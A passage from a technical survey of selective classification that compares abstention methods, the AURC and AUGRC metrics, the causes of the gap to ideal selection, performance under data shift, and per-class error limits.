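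The benchmark groups the methods into three families. "Learn-to-abstain" methods add an abstention class, as Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training do. "Learn-to-select" methods train a separate selection output for a target coverage, as SelectiveNet does. "Score-based" methods compute a confidence score for a classifier's answers and apply a threshold to it. This family includes the softmax response, ensembles of ten networks, and networks that were trained with a reject output but select their answers by class probability, as Feng and colleagues recommended.

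Pugnana and colleagues trained each method on 60% of a data set, used 10% for tuning, chose the threshold on another 10%, and tested the method on the remaining 20%. The target coverages ranged from 70% to 99%. To compare data sets of different difficulty, they divided each selective error rate by the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than that classifier. The table gives the average values for the two best and two worst methods in each group of data sets.

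| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

SELE and REG, which reserve half of the training data for learning where the classifier goes wrong, already performed worse at 99% coverage. This suggests that the smaller training set made the classifier worse. REG also ranked its answers poorly. On data sets with more than two classes, it performed no better when it declined 30% of the inputs than when it declined 1%.

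No family of methods was clearly best. At every coverage, between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The ensemble with the softmax response always ranked first, but it takes ten times as long to train as a single network. The plain softmax response was never significantly worse than the top methods, while Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet each were at least once. SelectiveNet was never significantly worse when its answers were selected by class probability, as Feng and colleagues advise, but the version with their entropy term still was at least once.

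These results are much less favourable to trained rejection than the CIFAR-10 figures from 2019 and 2020. But the benchmark's rankings come from one training run per method on each data set, with only the test inputs resampled, so they partly reflect luck in training.

### Coverage, rare classes and random pixels

The methods mostly kept to their target coverage. If any shortfall counts as a failure, they met the target only about half the time on two-class data. Chance alone would produce roughly that rate, because a threshold set on a finite sample lands slightly too high about as often as slightly too low. With a tolerance of two percentage points, self-adaptive training, the best method on two-class data, met the target 98% of the time.

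The methods differed more in which inputs they declined. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data. They divided the rarer class's share of the answered inputs by its share of all inputs. A value of 1 means that the method declines both classes at the same rate. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods scored below 0.5, and SelectiveNet scored lowest, at 0.375.

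Suppose that 200 of 1,000 loan applicants will default. At 70% coverage and a value of 0.375, only about 53 of the 700 applicants the classifier answers are future defaulters. It answers 26% of the defaulters and 81% of the others. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a rare class is often harder to recognize and Chow's rule would decline it more often too. But a bank employee who receives the applications the classifier declines to predict may treat a referral as a sign of a bad applicant. Only two methods, PlugInAUC and AUCross, declined both classes about equally often. Both aim to preserve the ranking of one class above the other rather than to minimize errors.

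Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection with guaranteed risk also did worse here than in their own tests. At the strictest target, a tenth of the crude guess's error rate, the observed error averaged about a third of the target for the ensemble but almost three times the target for REG. Small held-out sets are a likely reason, because they make a low risk hard to certify. If no threshold passes, the search still ends at some strict threshold, which isn't guaranteed to meet the user's target.

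The test on unfamiliar inputs used pictures of random pixels, which a classifier should always decline. No method declined all of them on every data set. The best method, an ensemble that declines when the entropy of its output is high, answered 22% of them on average, and the ensemble that ranked first at catching ordinary errors answered 35%. On one collection of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all the noise pictures, and only REG and the entropy ensemble declined them all. A method that is among the worst at catching ordinary errors can therefore be among the best at declining noise.

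Jäger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already argued that researchers test for too few kinds of failure. Four separate fields worked on detecting a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. Some looked only at changes that alter the correct label, as when an unknown animal appears in place of a dog. In most applications, changes that leave the label intact, such as fog in front of the dog, will cause errors as well. The study's large comparison found the softmax response often hard to beat, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

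### Should errors count among the answers or among all inputs?

Comparisons like these need a single score for each method, and the usual one, AURC, gives very different weights to errors at different ranks. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC unsuitable for ranking methods. They replace selective risk with what they call generalized risk, which divides the errors among the answered inputs by the number of all inputs. The area under the resulting curve is AUGRC:

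$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the top } i}{n}$$

The ten predictions from the start, with errors at ranks 5, 8 and 9, have an AUGRC of (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 100, or 0.11, compared with an AURC of 0.139. The AUGRC is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is misclassified and the second does not rank above it.

The weight of an error falls in equal steps from the top rank to the bottom with AUGRC, but steeply at first with AURC. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error at the very top adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. The next table shows how this can affect a comparison, again with ten predictions. Its third column gives the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranks higher.

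| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The classifier in the last row makes more errors than the one in the first row and puts fewer pairs in the right order, yet its AURC is better. AUGRC cannot do this, because in a large test set it depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the share $R$ of correctly ordered pairs:

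$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

An improvement in either lowers it. (For the ten predictions the formula gives 0.095, and the difference from 0.11 disappears as the test set grows.)

Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, selecting by its abstention output, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout but a worse AURC. Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the worse AURC because they were among its most confident 27% of answers. Both methods made their most confident errors on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore heavily penalize a classifier for correctly naming what a picture shows.

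The study ranked 13 confidence measures on six data sets and repeated the ranking on 500 resampled test sets for each. The top three measures, or their order, differed between scores on five of the six data sets. This casts doubt on claims that a method is "state of the art" by a small margin in AURC. It does not mean that good methods became bad ones, and some of the difference may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the payoff for Deep Gamblers separately for each score.

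AURC still has a sensible meaning, which Franc and colleagues describe as the expected selective risk at a random target coverage. A patient who has received an answer also cares about selective risk, not errors per patient screened.

AURC and AUGRC differ less than the dispute suggests. Generalized risk is coverage times selective risk, so the two risks rank methods identically at any fixed coverage. The scores differ only in how they average over coverages, with AUGRC giving more weight to high coverage. If a hospital knows it will answer about 80% of its cases, the error rate near that coverage is more useful than either average. For general comparisons, AUGRC seems the better choice, mainly because a few bad labels cannot determine the result. Luo and colleagues' ranking reward for language models uses the AURC weights, so it may also be too sensitive to a few wrongly marked answers.

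### Why real classifiers fall below the ideal curve

A good score still doesn't explain why a classifier selects badly. Rabanser and Papernot start from the ideal curve, which belongs to a classifier that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If $a$ is the accuracy on all inputs and $c$ the coverage, the best possible accuracy among the answers is

$$\text{ideal accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a\end{cases}$$

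A network that is right on 80% of inputs could thus be right on every answer up to 80% coverage and on 89% of its answers at 90% coverage. The difference between this curve and the network's actual curve is the selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$. The area between the two curves is the excess AURC of Geifman and colleagues.

The analysis gives an upper limit for the gap as a sum of five terms:

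$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{noise}}$ is the share of answered inputs that even the best conceivable classifier would get wrong, because their labels are partly random.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy lost on the answered inputs because the network is too simple to match that classifier.
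- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. It compares the network's average chance of being right on the inputs it answers with its average chance on the best selection of the same size.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ is the chance error from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of its size.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{other}}$ covers imperfect training and inputs that have changed since training.

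The inequality can fail with the printed formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, which is zero for a two-class network that always answers "yes" where "yes" is right a quarter of the time. At 25% coverage the gap is then 0.75, but the terms add up to only 0.25. Defining $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ as the lost accuracy, as above, repairs the inequality. But then the noise and model terms already add up to the whole error rate among the answers, so the inequality holds even without the ranking term. The inequality is therefore useful as a list of causes, but experiments are needed to measure how much of the gap each one produces.

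The point about rescaling holds without the inequality. Suppose a formula corrects a network's confidence scores, turning 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.6, but keeps the inputs in the same order. The most confident 70% of inputs are then the same as before, with the same errors. This is true at every coverage, so such a correction cannot improve the risk-coverage curve.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, is a partial exception. It divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax, and with three or more classes this can change the order of two inputs. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, while at $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. They expect such swaps to be rare, and in their tests on CIFAR-100 temperature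 scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Corrections that sort scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, since all the inputs in a bin end up tied.

### Experiments on each cause

To isolate the ranking, Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of obtaining confidence scores on three network designs. Temperature scaling barely changed the gap, self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks reduced it most. An ensemble also ranked first in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. The improvement apparently comes from new information about each input, and several ordinary networks provide more of it than one network with a reject output.

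They also trained a small additional network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, which answers were wrong. If it does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information about errors that the confidence doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10 the additional network had almost no advantage, so a better ranking method could gain little. On CIFAR-100 it clearly beat the plain softmax response but not self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 models of car, every method except the ensemble left room for improvement. CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor dataset for telling rejection methods apart, although many have been tested on it.

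For the effect of network size, they trained a small network, a ResNet-18 and a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and the gap shrank as the networks became more capable. For the effect of noise, they used new labels from several people for the CIFAR pictures and tested on the 10%, 25% and 50% of pictures with the most disagreement. Noisier labels lowered the curve. A small test with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, pointed the same way:

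| Model and questions | Excess AURC |
|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.114 |
| 12 billion weights, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.091 |
| 4 billion weights, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.107 |
| 12 billion weights, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.082 |
| 4 billion weights, easiest quarter of MMLU | 0.018 |
| 4 billion weights, noisiest quarter of MMLU | 0.316 |

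The experiments only partly separate the causes. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that a larger network is more accurate and usually ranks better too. Traub and colleagues add that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although it was meant to remove that influence. The difference between 0.018 and 0.316 is large, but the researchers sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on them, so the "noisiest" quarter probably contains many questions that are merely hard.

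### When the data change

The fifth term includes changed data, and the test results are consistent with this. Rabanser and Papernot added corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to CIFAR-10 images, and separately tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. In both cases the curve fell further below the ideal, and heavier corruption widened the gap.

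In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or the probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise, it suggests whether to do a biopsy. They then applied the networks and all thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

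| Measure | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Images referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 83.7% |
| Malignant image scored above a benign one, share of pairs | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 1.4 points | 19.0 points |

The high referral rate is in one sense the right response, because the system had become less reliable. But it answered only about 100 of the 614 images, so it would save a radiologist little work, and the large calibration gap means that the probabilities behind those answers were a poor guide to their accuracy. The collections also differ in several ways, including the share of malignant images (about 71% in TN5000 and 38% in TN3K) and how the nodules were outlined, and the study doesn't show which difference caused the change. It does show that coverage measured at one site may be useless for predicting coverage at another.

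*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested one network, trained once, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so despite its name it provides no evidence about changed data. It examined whether confidence ranks predictions better when combined with a second signal, the distance between a picture's internal representation and the average for the predicted class. Adding this distance made the ranking worse. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by a combination of entropy, the highest probability and distance.

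A poor ranking also made it harder to certify a threshold. With 250 held-out pictures and a target error of 5%, entropy gave a certified coverage of 71%, while no threshold on the combined score could be certified. With 1,000 pictures, certified coverage was 85% for entropy and 81% for the combined score.

### A separate error limit for each class

All these measures average over classes, so a classifier can meet its target mostly by answering on the common ones, as the pathology network did. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) instead lets the user set a separate error limit for each of two classes, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. The goal is to find the classifier that abstains least often while staying within both limits. Lei introduced a closely related framework in 2014. The new paper adds a version that can train neural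 networks and a theory of how much data it needs.

The method learns a region for each of the two classes. The "malignant" region must contain all but a share $\alpha_1$ of the malignant cases, and the "benign" region all but a share $\alpha_0$ of the benign ones. The classifier predicts a class when a case falls in only one region and abstains when it falls in both. Lowering $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ makes both regions larger, so they overlap more.

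Kalan and colleagues prove that the method abstains more often than the best possible rule by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and that no method can do better in general. Halving this excess takes about four times as much data. The error limits hold only approximately, with a tolerance that depends on the number of examples of each class, so the guarantee is loosest for rare classes. A user can remove the tolerance on average by occasionally enlarging a region at random, but this increases abstention.

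The limit applies to errors as a share of all cases in a class, including those the classifier declines, so it is closer to generalized risk than to selective risk. In the thyroid study, the system suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant images, an error rate of 0.4% that would satisfy a strict limit. But it made that suggestion for only about 443 images in total, so about 3% of the images with a reassuring answer showed a malignant nodule. A classifier can also meet its limits by declining nearly every case in a class. If it declines 900 of 1,000 malignant cases and $\alpha_1$ is 5%, half of its answers on the other 100 may be wrong. With per-class limits, good results on a common class can't offset errors on a rare one, but the limits don't ensure that cases in the rare class receive answers or that those answers are reliable.

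### What a fair test of a marker-trained network needs

Networks that learned from a marker when to abstain have rarely been included in these large comparisons. A fair test would compare them with a confidence threshold at equal coverage, because most of the abstaining network's apparent lead in the blur experiment came from answering fewer pictures. The test would also need several training runs and many pictures. Suppose two methods have true error rates of 1.05% and 0.86% at 80% coverage, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison of the softmax response with SelectiveNet. On 10,000 test pictures, they would make about 84 and 69 errors. If their errors were independent, chance alone would typically shift that difference of about 15 errors by about 12.

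Both methods should use the same base network design, training time and unaltered training pictures. Otherwise one method may seem better at rejecting because its classifier is more accurate, as was partly the case with Deep Gamblers. Repeating the selection with the marker-trained network's class probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did with their own network, would show whether the abstention output itself contributes anything.

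The thresholds have to be set on data not used in training. Gogulapati does this well, using separate pictures for training the network, choosing when to stop, fitting the scores, setting the threshold and testing. For a marker-trained network, the pictures used to set the threshold should also be free of the marker. If 10% of them carry it and the network declines all of those, a threshold for 80% coverage has to decline only another 10% of the total, or one in nine of the unmarked pictures. Coverage on unmarked pictures would then be 89%, so the comparison would no longer be at equal coverage.

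Most importantly, the test set should not contain the marker. A network that has learned to recognize smudges will decline smudged pictures almost perfectly, but this is little evidence of whether it declines other pictures it would get wrong. Thulasidasan's smudge experiment came close to a fair test because it used the same network design for both methods and gave full risk-coverage curves, but a tenth of its test pictures had a smudge. Marked pictures should be in a separate test that counts how many of the declined ones the network could have classified.
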